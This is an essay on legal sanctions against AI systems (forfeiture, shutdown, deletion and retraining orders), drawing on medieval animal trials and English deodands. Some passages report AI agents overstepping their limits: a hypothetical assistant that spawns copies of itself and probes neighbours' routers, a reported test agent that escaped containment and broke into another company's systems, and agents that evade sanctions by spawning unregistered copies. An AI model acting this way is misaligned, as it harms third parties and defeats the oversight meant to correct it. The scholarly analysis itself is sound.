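# Sanctions Aimed at AI Systems: Forfeiture, Shutdown and Retraining Orders

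## What it means to sanction an AI system

A sanction on an AI system is a measure that a court or regulator imposes on the system because of harm or illegality, whether or not people also face measures such as damages, fines or prison. The authority may order someone to hand over the system, switch it off, delete it or retrain it.

Sanctions on AI systems usually arise from work that a person has delegated to an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt 2026) describes a start-up whose founder leaves the market research, the prototype and the investor pitch to three agents and oversees none of them. One agent may breach a website's terms of service, another may infringe a patent, and the third may produce forecasts that amount to fraud, although the founder asked for none of this. An injured party can sue the founder but may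 not win. A court or regulator could also act against the agents.

### Acting on a person and acting on a thing

Lawyers call an action against a person *in personam* and an action against a thing *in rem*. A court acts on a thing when it arrests a ship over an unpaid debt or orders the destruction of a dangerous dog.

Legal action against a thing is still directed at people. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Marshal's Manual*, the court may arrest a ship in Australian waters as security for money claimed from its owner or operator, and a judge may order its sale if nobody provides other security. For some claims the court may even arrest a different ship, if its owner is the person who would be liable for the first one. That rule makes sense only if the real target is the owner's money. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) makes the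 same point about an American case of 1828, *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*. The court decided who could possess the casks and did not hold them responsible for anything. Such a decision binds everyone with an interest in the goods, including owners whom nobody can find.

Alexander and colleagues found that, as of 2025, every jurisdiction that had ruled on the matter classed AI systems as objects, so only a person or company could be liable for what they did. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) likewise describes AI systems in criminal law as property or products, with no legal capacity to act and no guilty mind. Some scholars would give AI systems legal personhood, but for now every order is addressed to a person or company. A judge who wants a model retrained has to order its developer or owner to do it, and that developer or owner is in contempt of court if the retraining isn't done.

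### What "the system" could be

A dog has one body. With an AI system it is less obvious what the order should name.

In training, a developer's computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful output. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. To use the model, a company loads the weights onto its computers, often runs many copies at once, and gives them instructions, tools (such as a web browser or payment card) and permissions. A model set up this way is a deployment, and one set of weights may serve thousands of deployments at different firms. A developer also sells successive models under one name, so "the system" could mean a whole product line.

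Suppose a debt collector uses forty copies of a model to phone debtors, and one copy threatens a debtor with arrest. A court orders the firm to stop that copy. The other thirty-nine keep calling with the same weights and instructions, and any of them may make the same threat on a similar call. The firm can also start a replacement from the saved weights. If the court instead orders the developer to withdraw the weights everywhere, a hospital that uses the model to summarise notes loses it too, even though the threat may have come from the debt collector's own instructions. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, no order to the developer will affect the copies on other people's machines.

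Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, reach the same view of robots: it would make no logical sense to stop only the one that did the harm while others run the same code. They allow an exception for a manufacturing defect in a single robot or batch. The counterpart in the example would be a copy that went wrong because of something in its own stored memory. They add that in fleets that pool what they learn, such as self-driving cars, a fault may spread to every vehicle, and all of them would have to stop unless engineers could isolate the faulty input.

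*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how much worse the problem becomes when agents create other agents. In its story, set in 2030, a user lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source models to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

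Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identification, which ties each act to a human who can answer for it, from thick identification, which sorts the AI entities themselves into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals. An authority needs only thin identification to influence people, but it needs both kinds to influence the AI agent. The paper explains why with the example of twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty does not care about Anna, no punishment will change Betty's conduct. If the twins are content so long as either of them gets her way, the authority has to punish both.

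Replacing the sanctioned agent is another way to evade a sanction. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a corporation has to register a new subsidiary, whereas an AI agent can currently create lasting copies and sub-agents without registering them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) asks whether a sanctioned operator should be free to launch a "new" agent, and suggests that agents could inherit the reputation of whoever created them.

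### Four measures

A forfeiture order transfers an AI system, or its value, from its owner to the state or a victim. Officers can seize a robot or a vehicle by taking the machine, but if they take a copy of a model's file, the owner still has the original. Forfeiture of a model therefore deprives the owner of something only if the owner must give up every copy or pay its value. The owner and any customers who relied on the system bear the loss.

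A shutdown order requires an operator to stop running a system, temporarily or permanently, whether or not anyone keeps the weights. The operator ends the running copies and cuts off access, so it loses the income and its users lose the service. *Article 3*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines two related measures in European law. A recall aims to bring a system back from the businesses that use it, take it out of service or disable it, while a withdrawal aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Because a shutdown does not itself destroy the weights, the authority can lift it later, and engineers can study the fault in the meantime. Shutdown is more difficult when the machines already belong to customers who had no part in the case. Lemley and Casey think that a court may order a company to stop supporting its product, but that an "upgrade" designed to disable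 other people's machines probably goes too far.

A deletion order requires the developer to destroy a model's weights, including backups and any other copies it holds. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement when it is ordered because the developer obtained its data unlawfully. The developer loses what it spent on training, and every firm that built on the model has to find another. Complete deletion is permanent but hard to prove, because an inspector can confirm that a file is gone from one disk without knowing whether a copy survives on another.

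Lemley and Casey use "robot death penalty" to mean deletion in this sense, the destruction of all the underlying code. They want courts to use it rarely, because it destroys whatever the system did well along with the fault. Courts would need strong evidence that the system does more harm than good and that no milder remedy would work. Some developers have their own reasons to avoid deletion. Arbel and colleagues report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to preserving its models' weights, partly because models that act to avoid shutdown pose a safety risk.

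A retraining order requires a change in behaviour, through further training or some other modification. The developer's engineers alter the model, test it and release a new version. They may also go back to an earlier version that behaved well and develop it differently. Such orders are hard to write because an American injunction must state specifically what the defendant has to do, so a court cannot just order a company to "obey the law". Lemley and Casey imagine an order to stop a car whenever the chance that a pedestrian is about to enter the intersection exceeds 0.2 percent. They would prefer courts to name a result and leave the method to the company, with enough time for testing, since rushed code is often bad. The developer pays for the work, and the altered system may perform worse for users. An advantage over older product remedies is that a software update can also correct machines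 the company has already sold.

### What a sanction is for

Deterrence discourages wrongdoing through the prospect of a penalty. Specific deterrence discourages the sanctioned party from offending again, and general deterrence discourages others by example. Applying either idea to an AI system first requires identifying whom the sanction is meant to deter. An owner who loses a valuable model has an ordinary reason to take more care next time, and so do the owner's competitors.

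Scholars disagree about whether an AI system can itself be deterred. Arbel and colleagues think it can, because capable agents already adjust to costs and obstacles, and a sanction that impedes an agent's goals is one more obstacle. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that present systems cannot be deterred, because updating or terminating a model changes an artifact, and the model had no career or standing to protect when it selected the harmful action. Kolt is unsure, because the motives of AI agents may differ markedly from those of people and corporations. Much depends on whether an agent has any information about the sanction when it acts and whether the sanction would obstruct something it is pursuing.

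Expression is the public condemnation a sanction conveys and what the sanction gives to victims. Lemley and Casey accept that punishing a robot might help a victim psychologically, but they consider it wasteful and compare it to kicking a puppy that cannot understand why it hurts.

Incapacitation makes further harm impossible or harder whatever the offender wants, so it needs no theory of machine motives. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, relies on it for agents that keep no memory between sessions. The penalties begin with warnings, followed by limits on how often an agent may act, suspension of privileges, and finally a ban. Limiting how often a harmful agent may act slows it down even if it does not remember the last penalty.

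Pursuing these aims risks displacement, the shifting of blame or liability from people to the AI system. DeBardeleben describes an incident in July 2026 in which an agent under test at OpenAI escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody directed the individual steps, but OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploits, had reduced its tendency to refuse such work and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben objects that saying the model "went rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place. An order to delete the model might have had the same effect, by closing the matter before anyone examined OpenAI's decisions. But it might instead have drawn attention to those decisions, since OpenAI would have borne the loss.

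People are probably most tempted to blame the machine when no person is clearly liable, and such cases are easy to construct. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers whether the law could convict each of four parties in five crimes involving AI agents. Only one of the twenty answers is a clear yes, while ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine are no. These totals somewhat overstate the gap in liability, because five of the nine noes concern the AI agent itself, which no court could convict.

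### Sanction and precaution

The same physical act, such as shutting a system down, can be a sanction or a precaution. It is a sanction if it responds to past wrongdoing, so the authority must first establish a breach. A precaution guards against future danger and may be justified even when nobody has done anything wrong, provided the authority first establishes a risk.

British law on dangerous dogs takes account of both past offences and future danger. According to the Sentencing Council's *Destruction and contingent destruction order*, a court that convicts someone of certain offences must order the dog's destruction unless it is satisfied that the dog would not endanger public safety. The *Dangerous Dogs (Amendment) Act 1997* is more precautionary, letting a justice of the peace order a dog's destruction even when nobody is prosecuted, for instance because the owner has disappeared. It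 also allows a conditional order that spares the dog if the owner keeps it under control by muzzling it or having it neutered, which is about as close as animal law comes to a retraining order.

Rules for AI also mix responses to breaches with precautions against danger. *Article 93*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to meet its legal obligations, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It does not specify whether a recall requires a breach or a danger. An American case from 2026 was closer to a precaution. According to DeBardeleben, the government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concern about the models' capabilities. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it shut down access to both models for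 all users.

A precautionary order may incapacitate an AI system as effectively as any sanction, but it condemns nobody. It also gives developers less reason to avoid wrongdoing, since a careful developer with a powerful model may receive the same order as a careless one.

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence answers every question about sanctioning AI systems. Historical records of animal trials and deodands (things that English law forfeited until 1846 because they had caused a death) can show what communities did to non-human offenders and what reasons they gave, but seldom whether anyone behaved better afterwards. Philosophers can assess whether punishing a machine makes sense and who deserves blame in its place. Economic models can predict how owners and developers would respond to a given penalty, but the predictions are only as good as the assumptions about what those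 people know and can afford.

Displacement is partly a matter of human psychology, so surveys and experiments are the natural way to study it, though a participant reading a short story about a robot is in a different position from a juror or a victim. Enforcement cases show what authorities order and whether companies comply, but there are few of them, and nobody can observe what the same company would have done without the order. Technical experiments on models are the only direct evidence of whether retraining removes a behaviour or hides it, and of what a model learns from the process. Researchers can repeat these experiments on exact copies of a model, but the results may not hold for the next model.

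## Court records of animals put on trial

From the thirteenth century to the eighteenth, and occasionally later, courts in parts of Europe tried animals for killing people or eating crops. Animals tried for killing were usually somebody's livestock, so the court had to decide what to do about the owner as well as the animal. A court that acts against an AI system also has to decide what to do about its owner.

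According to Dinzelbacher's *Animal Trials* (2002), most of the known trials took place in France, and others in Switzerland, Tyrol, Germany and the Netherlands. England seems to have had none before the eighteenth century, though animals that killed people were forfeited there as deodands. The courts relied on custom, and Dinzelbacher found no statute or town code that allowed anyone to summon an animal before a judge.

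### The two procedures

Secular courts tried individual domestic animals that had killed or injured someone. Most were pigs, which townspeople let roam the streets in large numbers. *The Historical and Contemporary Prosecution and Punishment of Animals* (Girgen, 2003) describes how a case usually proceeded. Someone made a formal complaint, officers arrested the animal, a public prosecutor drew up the accusation, and witnesses testified before a judge. Magistrates could also start a case without a charge from the victim's family. The animal was sometimes held in the same prison as people. At Pont de Larche in 1408, the jailer kept a pig for more than three weeks and charged two deniers a day for its food, the same as for a man.

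Whether the animal had a lawyer is less certain. Girgen describes judges assigning one, but Sykes (2011), in *Human Drama, Animal Trials*, reports that animals in secular courts usually had no lawyer, and neither did people too poor to pay for one.

The usual sentence was death, and a professional hangman carried it out for his normal fee. In 1403 the Paris executioner claimed his expenses for a journey to execute a pig. Judges sometimes confiscated a valuable ox or horse instead of having it killed. In 1712 an Austrian court locked a dog in an iron cage on the market square for a year because it had bitten a town councillor. In 1750 a French court sentenced a man to death for bestiality but acquitted the donkey after the local prior and leading residents certified her good character.

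Church courts handled pests such as locusts, mice and weevils, which nobody owned or could round up. Villagers complained to the bishop's court, and the judge sent someone to inspect the damage and ordered public prayers. If the pests stayed, the court summoned them and appointed a lawyer for them. In the diocese of Lausanne, a messenger delivered the summons, and at the hearing the judge took one of the creatures in his hand and told it to leave the area by a certain date. The time allowed was often six days. The pests usually stayed, and the judge then pronounced an anathema, a solemn curse.

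Defence lawyers took this work seriously. They began with delaying tactics, then denied that the court had any power over animals, and as a last resort defended what the animals had done. In the best-known story, the sixteenth-century French jurist Bartholomew Chassenée represented the rats of Autun. He argued that one summons could not reach rats living in many villages, and later that cats made the journey to court too dangerous. Dinzelbacher suspects that Chassenée wrote about some of his famous cases but never argued them in court. At Saint-Julien in 1587, villagers offered the weevils in their vineyards a separate piece of land. The weevils' lawyer rejected it as barren, and the judge sent experts to inspect it. The outcome is unknown because rodents or insects destroyed the last page of the file.

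### Falaise and Savigny

In 1386 a sow in Falaise, Normandy, attacked a baby in its cradle. According to a contemporary record quoted by Discover Wildlife, the baby was the child of Jonnet le Macon and died of the injuries to its face. The court sentenced the sow to be wounded similarly, on the head and forelegs, and then hanged. By Girgen's account, she was dressed in human clothes and killed in the public square by an executioner wearing new gloves he had received for the occasion. A fresco of the scene remained in the local church until it was whitewashed in 1820.

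The hangman's receipt for the sow's execution survives, and it lists his gloves. Other details are less certain. The London Review of Books' *Animal Trials* describes the pig as wearing white gloves too, but this may be a mistaken reference to the hangman's pair. Girgen acknowledges that nobody knows whether the townspeople dressed the sow to mock her or to teach the spectators a lesson. The owner presumably lost the sow, but Girgen mentions no other penalty.

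The Savigny case is much better documented, because a notary wrote a long account of the proceedings, which Gins (2023) uses in *Casting Justice Before Swine*. Shortly before Christmas 1456, at Savigny-sur-Étang in Burgundy, people caught a sow and her six piglets with the body of five-year-old Jehan Martin. Officers of the Lady of Savigny locked up the pigs. They left the owner, Jehan Bailly, free, although the notary listed him as the only defendant and blamed the death on his negligence.

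At the hearing in January 1457, the judge asked Bailly three times whether he knew any reason to spare the sow. Bailly replied that he did not want to say anything. Gins thinks he kept quiet to protect himself, since the court already considered him negligent. No lawyer spoke for the sow, so his silence left her without a defence. The judge consulted experts on Burgundian custom, confiscated the sow, and ordered the executioner to hang her from a tree by her hind feet. The executioner had come from Chalon-sur-Saône, about 60 kilometres away.

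Nobody could prove that the six piglets had eaten any of the body, so the court offered to return them if Bailly would accept responsibility for their future behaviour. He refused, presumably because he decided that they were not worth the risk, and they went to the Lady of Savigny. Bailly stayed out of prison but lost seven pigs in total.

### How far to trust the records

Most modern accounts rely on Edward Payson Evans's book *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* (1906), which lists cases from the ninth century to the twentieth. Girgen puts the number at more than 191. The list includes both hangings of pigs and curses on insects, and it is certainly incomplete, because many courts kept poor records or lost them. It also leans heavily towards convictions, as Evans recognised, because an execution left a bill while an acquittal often left no record. Nobody can therefore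 calculate from the list how often courts found animals guilty.

Some of the entries were not trials. Evans wrote that in 1266, at Fontenay-aux-Roses near Paris, monks ordered the burning of a pig convicted of eating a child. Girgen and Sykes both repeat the story and call it the first secular trial in medieval Europe. Frank, in *The Pig That Was Not Convicted of Homicide*, checked the two early texts behind the story and found no charge, hearing or verdict in either. In both, a steward burns the pig in *la cour*, which Frank reads as a courtyard but Evans seems to have taken for a court of law. The villagers may have burned the pig because they considered it unclean. Frank wants historians to recheck the other famous cases.

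Accounts of the Savigny trial also contain errors. One historian claimed that the sow confessed under torture, but Gins found no evidence of this in the trial record or in the two books the historian cited. Girgen and Humphrey (2011), in *Bugs and Beasts Before the Law*, both report that the court spared the piglets partly because they were young. According to Gins's summary of the record, the court spared them for lack of proof. A Victorian miscellany quoted by the Library of Congress mentions the piglets' youth and their mother's bad example, but it also misspells the village as "Lavegny". The notary's text survives only in a transcript published in 1829, and nobody has found the manuscript since.

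Clerks in Burgundy recorded the cost of hanging pigs among their ordinary expenses, with no sign that they found it odd. A receipt for an execution is good evidence that officials paid for it, but it does not prove that a judge heard witnesses first.

### Why communities held the trials

Historians have asked what people gained by paying for a court, a prison and a hangman when a villager with a knife could have killed the sow of Savigny at no cost.

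The psychologist Humphrey thinks animal trials reassured the communities that held them. In his view, when a pig killed a baby whose mother was at mass, the world seemed lawless, and treating the death as a crime restored a sense of order. He cites trials that revenge and public safety can't fully explain, such as that of a dead pope in Rome at the end of the ninth century. The legal scholar Paul Schiff Berman argued similarly in 1994 that a trial let a community build a story around a shocking event and repair the damage. Gins objects that this theory assumes medieval people lived in constant fear. A trial would also have alarmed the animal's owner more than it comforted him. The theory is difficult to test because notaries and clerks recorded what courts did and spent, not how the neighbours felt afterwards.

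Animal trials were most frequent around 1600, when learned law was flourishing, although some of that peak may only reflect better record-keeping. The historian Esther Cohen showed in 1986 that these dates do not fit the older view, held by Evans among others, that the trials were primitive superstition. She explained them as a product of popular belief and learned law together. Jurists and theologians often opposed the trials. Philippe de Beaumanoir, for instance, wrote in 1283 that beasts do not know good from evil and so can neither commit a crime nor understand a punishment. But villagers wanted protection from pests, and the lawyers they hired put that wish into legal form, which helped to keep the church trials going.

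Dinzelbacher gives more weight to crisis and social control. Epidemics, economic decline and conflict had made people insecure, and prosecuting a pig let the authorities show that they were keeping order, whether or not the prosecution did any good. The Savigny case gives this some support. The lady's court seems to have lacked the power to impose the most severe punishments, and Gins suggests that it brought in the Duke of Burgundy's counsellor and notary to make the execution legitimate. Hanging the sow may have let a minor lordship act like a major one. Dinzelbacher's full explanation has six factors, including religious belief, the comfort of ritual and the income of lawyers, so almost any case will fit at least one of them.

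Money is the simplest explanation for the trials, and Beaumanoir favoured it, blaming lords who took a share of the penalties. The economist Peter Leeson argued in 2013 that the church encouraged belief in vermin trials to bring in more tithes, the payments that parishioners owed to it. When weevils first attacked Saint-Julien in the 1540s, the church court did tell people to pray, repent and pay their tithes. The church could take the credit if the insects left and blame the villagers' sins if they stayed. But the villagers themselves asked for these proceedings. Profit explains the pig trials even less well, because a lord earned nothing from a hanged pig and paid the hangman as much as he would for a person.

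Girgen attributes the trials to a desire for both order and revenge, citing the matching wounds at Falaise. Gins doubts that any general theory can cover so many places and centuries, and interprets the Savigny trial as a community reasserting that humans rank above animals. Gins's caution seems right, since a village desperate to save its grapes and a court hanging a sow for killing a child may have had different motives.

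### What the trials achieved

Hanging the sow of Savigny ensured that she would not kill again, but according to Dinzelbacher, people could lawfully kill a dangerous animal without a trial. In towns where pigs roamed the streets, killing one also left most of the danger in place.

Some officials said they were deterring other animals. In 1595 the authorities in Leiden executed a dog that had bitten a child "in order to deter all other dogs". Dinzelbacher asks how many dogs could have been watching, and a dog that did watch would hardly have connected the execution with the bite. According to the same document, the dog confessed without torture, so the officials may have been following the standard wording for human criminals.

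Punishing animals was more likely to influence people than other animals. When a court at Senlis condemned a sow in 1567 for killing a baby, it warned local residents to watch their animals or face a fine and possibly physical punishment. Laurent Bouchel, a French writer of the time, thought that parents and nurses who saw a pig on the gallows learned not to leave infants alone, and that owners learned to keep their animals shut up.

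The surviving documents don't show whether owners became more careful, as clerks recorded the animals that killed but not the pigs kept in their sties because of an earlier hanging. The hangings may have reduced the problem, but they did not end it. The Senlis warning came 181 years after the execution at Falaise, and Bouchel could still call the punishment familiar in 1615. Comparing child deaths in northern France with those in England, where courts did not try pigs, could show whether the hangings helped, but Dinzelbacher, who discusses the difference between the regions, gives no such count.

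The evidence is mixed on whether blame was shifted from people to animals. In Dijon in 1440, a carter lost control of his horses and ran over a boy. The court accepted that it was an accident, and the mayor and other officials then tried to seize the horses, perhaps to punish them. The officials seem to have been looking for something else to blame once the carter had been excused. But owners did not always escape punishment. When a horse killed a man at Bondy, near Paris, in 1317, its owner moved it out of the court's reach. The judges made him pay a fine and the value of the horse, and then had a model of the horse dragged to the gallows and hanged. The payments gave owners a reason to obey the court. Hanging the model could not incapacitate the horse, which was elsewhere, so it can only have been for the public.

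Girgen and Sykes also consider what the trials imply for animals' legal status today. Girgen regards hearings about dangerous dogs as a remnant of the old trials and wants them to offer more due process. One example is Taro, a dog that officials in New Jersey held for more than a thousand days in the 1990s after it injured a ten-year-old girl. The case cost over $100,000. Only a person can receive a pardon, so the governor spared Taro's life by cancelling the forfeiture, which was possible because the dog was property. Taro had to leave the state and go to a new owner, and both the old and new owners had to accept financial liability for anything the dog did next.

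Sykes concludes that formal legal status does not necessarily help whoever receives it. The pigs were tried as defendants, but the courts used the proceedings for human purposes and usually had the pigs killed. Legal personhood might likewise fail to protect an AI system, if the system has interests to protect.

### From animals to AI

*Governing “Things”* (Wilson, 2024) covers animal trials and algorithmic disgorgement in a single history of governing nonhumans, and argues that a desire for retribution has driven much of it. One of its main examples is a pig that a French court condemned in 1494 for killing a baby. The judge expressed horror at the crime, but he also said he was acting so "that an example may be made and justice maintained", so revenge was not his only stated aim. Disgorgement fits the argument less well than the pig's case does, because a regulator can order it without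 supposing that the model did anything wrong.

Wilson also points out that people design AI systems, unlike animals, for particular ends, and considers present systems unable to feel pain. Design affects who should answer for the harm. Bailly had not given his sow her appetite, and the court could at most fault him for failing to watch her. With an AI system, a court can also examine the developer's and the operator's choices, so sanctioning only the system would leave more human conduct unexamined.

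The analogy between the sow and an AI system is limited in three ways. Hanging the sow ensured that she would not kill again, but deleting one copy of a model does not stop other copies from causing the same harm. A court could order a model retrained and returned to use, whereas the judge had no way to change the sow before sending her home. An AI agent could perhaps also learn why another agent had been shut down, while no pig could learn why another had been killed.

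For a model that anyone can download, the church trials are a closer parallel than the pig trials, because the pests were numerous and interchangeable and no court could seize them all. According to Sykes, Evans reported that it was customary to catch a few and kill them in front of the judge during the curse.

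## Deodands and the forfeiture of things that caused harm

In England, the owner of a pig that killed a child lost the pig as a deodand or paid its value to the Crown. The same rule covered horses, carts, ships and pots of scalding water. The word comes from the Latin for "to be given to God". Because clerks often recorded both the thing and its price, deodand records show more clearly than the animal trials what happens when a court attributes a death to a thing and the owner pays.

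### From inquest to payment

After a sudden death, the coroner called a jury of local men to an inquest. The jurors decided how the person had died, whether an animal or object had caused the death and, if so, what it was worth. A sheriff or other local official then had to account for the money. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes the case of William Bonefaunt, a medieval Londoner who stood drunk and naked at the top of a stair to relieve himself, fell and died. The jury valued the stair at six pence (a fortieth of a pound), and one of the sheriffs had to account for that sum.

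*Carts, Ships, and Trains* (Butler, 2020) explains that the king's almoner was supposed to spend the money from deodands on pious causes, for the good of everyone's souls. But kings had granted the right to collect deodands to many bishops, landowners and towns, and they took the money instead. Historians disagree on whether an owner could choose between handing over the thing and paying the jury's price. Officials probably preferred the money because it was easier to collect than the thing itself.

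The jury did not have to find that the owner had done anything wrong. Lord Campbell, a lawyer who later steered the abolition of deodands through the House of Lords, explained the law there in February 1845. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, he said that he would lose his sword if another man took it without permission and killed someone with it. How much an owner forfeited could depend on whether the thing was moving. If a man fell while climbing the wheel of a stationary waggon, the owner forfeited only the wheel, but if the waggon was moving, the owner forfeited the waggon, the horses and the load. Anything fixed to a building was exempt.

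Medieval juries did not follow these rules closely. Bonefaunt's stair, for example, was presumably part of a building. Kirton-Darling, drawing on Anna Pervukhin's work, argues that juries largely created the law of deodands, and that judges and legal writers then tried to find principles in the juries' decisions.

### Low prices and high ones

Jurors chose which object to blame and set its value, so they could decide how much the owner lost. When a fulling mill at Stoke Goldington killed a man in 1377, the jury blamed only the moving part, which it valued at 3s. (three shillings, with twenty shillings to the pound), and the miller kept the mill. In 1386 a ten-year-old boy had an epileptic seizure on a ship at Boston, fell onto some rocks and died. The jurors could have blamed the ship, but they chose the rocks, which they valued at 4d. When a boatman at Billingsgate drowned after the manure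 heap he was standing on collapsed, the jury blamed the bottom of the heap, which was worth nothing.

Other valuations look like punishment. In 1336 a drunken sailor named Elias Ide slipped from a rope while climbing down a mast. The jury named only the rope but priced it at 10s., enough to buy a decent cow, and Butler wonders whether the jury was punishing the shipmaster for poor supervision. At Cauldwell in 1272 a workman climbed a ladder into a church belfry, looked for two pigeons and fell through an opening. Nothing suggests that the ladder had failed, yet the jury declared it a deodand. Kirton-Darling suspects that this was an informal safety penalty on the prior. The record also shows that the prior paid a fine for taking the ladder without authority.

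These are guesses, since medieval jurors seldom gave their reasons. But The Spectator reported the reason given by a later London jury, which imposed a deodand of £10 after a man died of injuries from Sir George Cayley's steam-carriage. The jurors wanted to show that they disapproved of steam-carriages on common roads.

People also sought the right to collect deodands for the money. In 1313 a merchant's servant drowned near Littleport with £50 of his master's takings sewn into his shirt. The bishop of Ely's officials declared the money a deodand, and the bishop kept it until the king told him to give it back.

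Some owners tried to avoid forfeiture. In 1285 the earl of Lincoln fled with a horse worth 40 marks (about £27) after a jury had declared it a deodand, and he later had to pay its full value and a fine. In a miracle story about Saint Thomas de Cantilupe, a couple's oxcart crushes their son, and they hide his body in bed because they are afraid of losing the cart and oxen. The saint brings the boy back to life. The story's audience probably shared the couple's fear of forfeiture.

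Parliament heard repeated complaints that deodands discouraged shipping. Petitions of 1377 and 1381 blamed them for a shrinking fleet, and one of 1399 claimed that nobody dared to build flat-bottomed boats for the Thames, and that this made food more expensive in London. The petitioners had an interest in exaggerating, but a careful owner could lose a boat as easily as a careless one, so the rule gave people a reason not to own boats. The king kept the right to deodands and waived it when it suited him.

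### Railway deaths

Historians have found valuable deodands in eighteenth-century Yorkshire, although the traditional account is that deodands faded after the Middle Ages and returned with the railways. The first recorded railway deodand was £2, imposed in 1833 on a wagon and its load of sand after a train killed a girl. By 1840 juries were imposing deodands of £500, £800 and £2,000.

In 1840, a collision at Harrow on the London and Birmingham Railway killed an engine driver, Joseph Simpson, and another man, William Dawson. The Spectator reported evidence that Simpson had failed to shut off all his steam at a red light and had ignored signals before. The inquest jury found Simpson guilty of murdering Dawson and placed a deodand of £2,000 on the engines and tenders. It also blamed the directors for employing such a reckless driver and for giving printed instructions to men who could not read.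 The lord of the manor had sent an agent to the inquest to claim the money.

The coroner was Thomas Wakley, a radical member of Parliament who had founded the medical journal *The Lancet*. Hansard records that in July 1846 he told the House of Commons about a £2,000 deodand on the same railway, almost certainly the same deodand. The Court of Queen's Bench had thrown out the inquisition, the formal record of the jury's findings, as worthless. Wakley said he had expected a challenge, so he had his solicitors draw it up. The Attorney General revised it, and a leading barrister then kept it for forty-eight hours and did not change a word.

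Campbell's speech of 1845 explains why large deodands were so easy to quash. The law applied to accidents. A death caused by gross negligence was manslaughter, and the jury should have accused whoever was guilty. A jury that justified a large deodand by citing the company's negligence therefore gave the company grounds to have it quashed. According to Campbell, juries had reversed the law by imposing no deodand on blameless owners, who legally owed one, while imposing deodands on negligent owners, who did not. He added that the owner was not properly on trial at an inquest, and that jurors who had just dealt with a violent death were in no state to punish anyone.

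On 24 December 1841 a Great Western luggage train ran into earth that had slipped from the side of Sonning Cutting, near Reading. The Spectator reported thirty-seven passengers, mostly stonemasons and their wives, in carriages between the engine and a long line of heavy waggons. When the engine stopped, the waggons crushed the carriages. Eight people died there and a ninth died later in hospital. The company's engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, told the inquest that passengers were safest near the front, because another train might run into the back.

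The jury returned a verdict of accidental death on the first eight victims, with a deodand of £1,000 on the engine, tender and carriages. It blamed the company for placing the passengers so close to the engine and for keeping too little watch on the cutting. A second jury added £100 for the man who died in hospital. *The Times* reported that friends of the dead would receive £100 each, and some of them seem to have petitioned the lord of the manor, Robert Palmer, for the money. He wrote to the paper that he doubted that any deodand would belong to him. The courts overturned both deodands and the company paid neither, though it did pay hospital bills for the injured. Kirton-Darling counts the Great Western litigation among several cases in which the Queen's Bench struck down large deodands on technical grounds.

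A deodand could be useful even when it raised almost no money. In 1844 a fireman on the Birmingham and Gloucester Railway was killed when, it seems, his head struck a bridge pillar about two feet from the line. The jury imposed a deodand of one shilling on the engine. According to The Spectator, a director admitted that the bridge was badly designed and promised to alter it immediately. The public hearing must have influenced him more than the shilling did. In 1833 another jury apparently persuaded a shipowner to support a dead man's widow just by threatening a deodand.

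### Abolition and the families' claim

The family of someone killed by a railway's negligence could not sue for damages, though a person who was injured could. Campbell told the Lords in May 1846, according to Hansard, that a railway company would be extremely sorry to break the Lord Chancellor's leg but would not care a farthing if it killed him. An 1842 newspaper report reprinted in Cuckfield Connections' *1842* (2020) describes the case of a Dr Carpue, who was hurt in a crash near Haywards Heath and won a verdict against the railway company. His servants died in the same crash, and their families could not sue.

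The usual justification was that a human life was too valuable to price. According to Hansard, Lord Brougham replied that the law had refused to give any value for a life because it could not give an infinite one.

Campbell thought deodands absurd, but according to Hansard he said in April 1845 that he would hardly venture to abolish them until Parliament had substituted some other check on negligence. Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, called them the only existing security against deaths from reckless conduct, although his own court had been quashing them. Campbell therefore promoted two bills together. The first abolished deodands and became law on 18 August 1846. The second, the *Fatal Accidents Act 1846*, followed eight days later and made anyone who caused a death by a "wrongful Act, Neglect, or Default" liable for damages for the victim's close family. According to Hansard, Campbell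 expected juries to award enough to teach careless companies "a proper lesson".

Butler writes that railway interests pushed for abolition, but Campbell complained that railway companies were resisting his reform and that one company could muster eighty votes in the Commons. Both could be true, because the companies stood to gain from the bill abolishing deodands and lose from the bill letting victims' families claim compensation.

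Parliament could instead have kept deodands and sent the money to the families. A writer in the *Monthly Law Magazine* had proposed something similar in 1841, and the Attorney General told the Commons in July 1846 that it was "very desirable". Kirton-Darling thinks the real objection was to the jury's freedom, which left companies unable to predict what a death would cost them. One member of Parliament, Stuart Wortley, warned that poor families would lose a cheap and quick source of compensation. He had a point, because under the new Act a family had to go to a civil court and prove both negligence and financial loss, and judges held that workers had accepted the dangers of their jobs. According to a Victorian article on Dickens Journals Online, a niece who depended entirely on her uncle could claim nothing for his death.

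Deodands mostly supplied a little human accountability where the law offered none, rather than displacing it. Before 1846 a bereaved family had no legal claim for a deodand to displace, and railway juries used deodands to criticise specific decisions by directors. Some families received money, though none could insist on a share. In 1825 two London widows were granted deodands of £50 on a coach and horses and £10 on a cask of ginger. After an accident on the Eastern Counties Railway in 1840, The Spectator reported that the lord of the manor meant to divide the deodand among three widows, but that the company was said to have no intention of paying.

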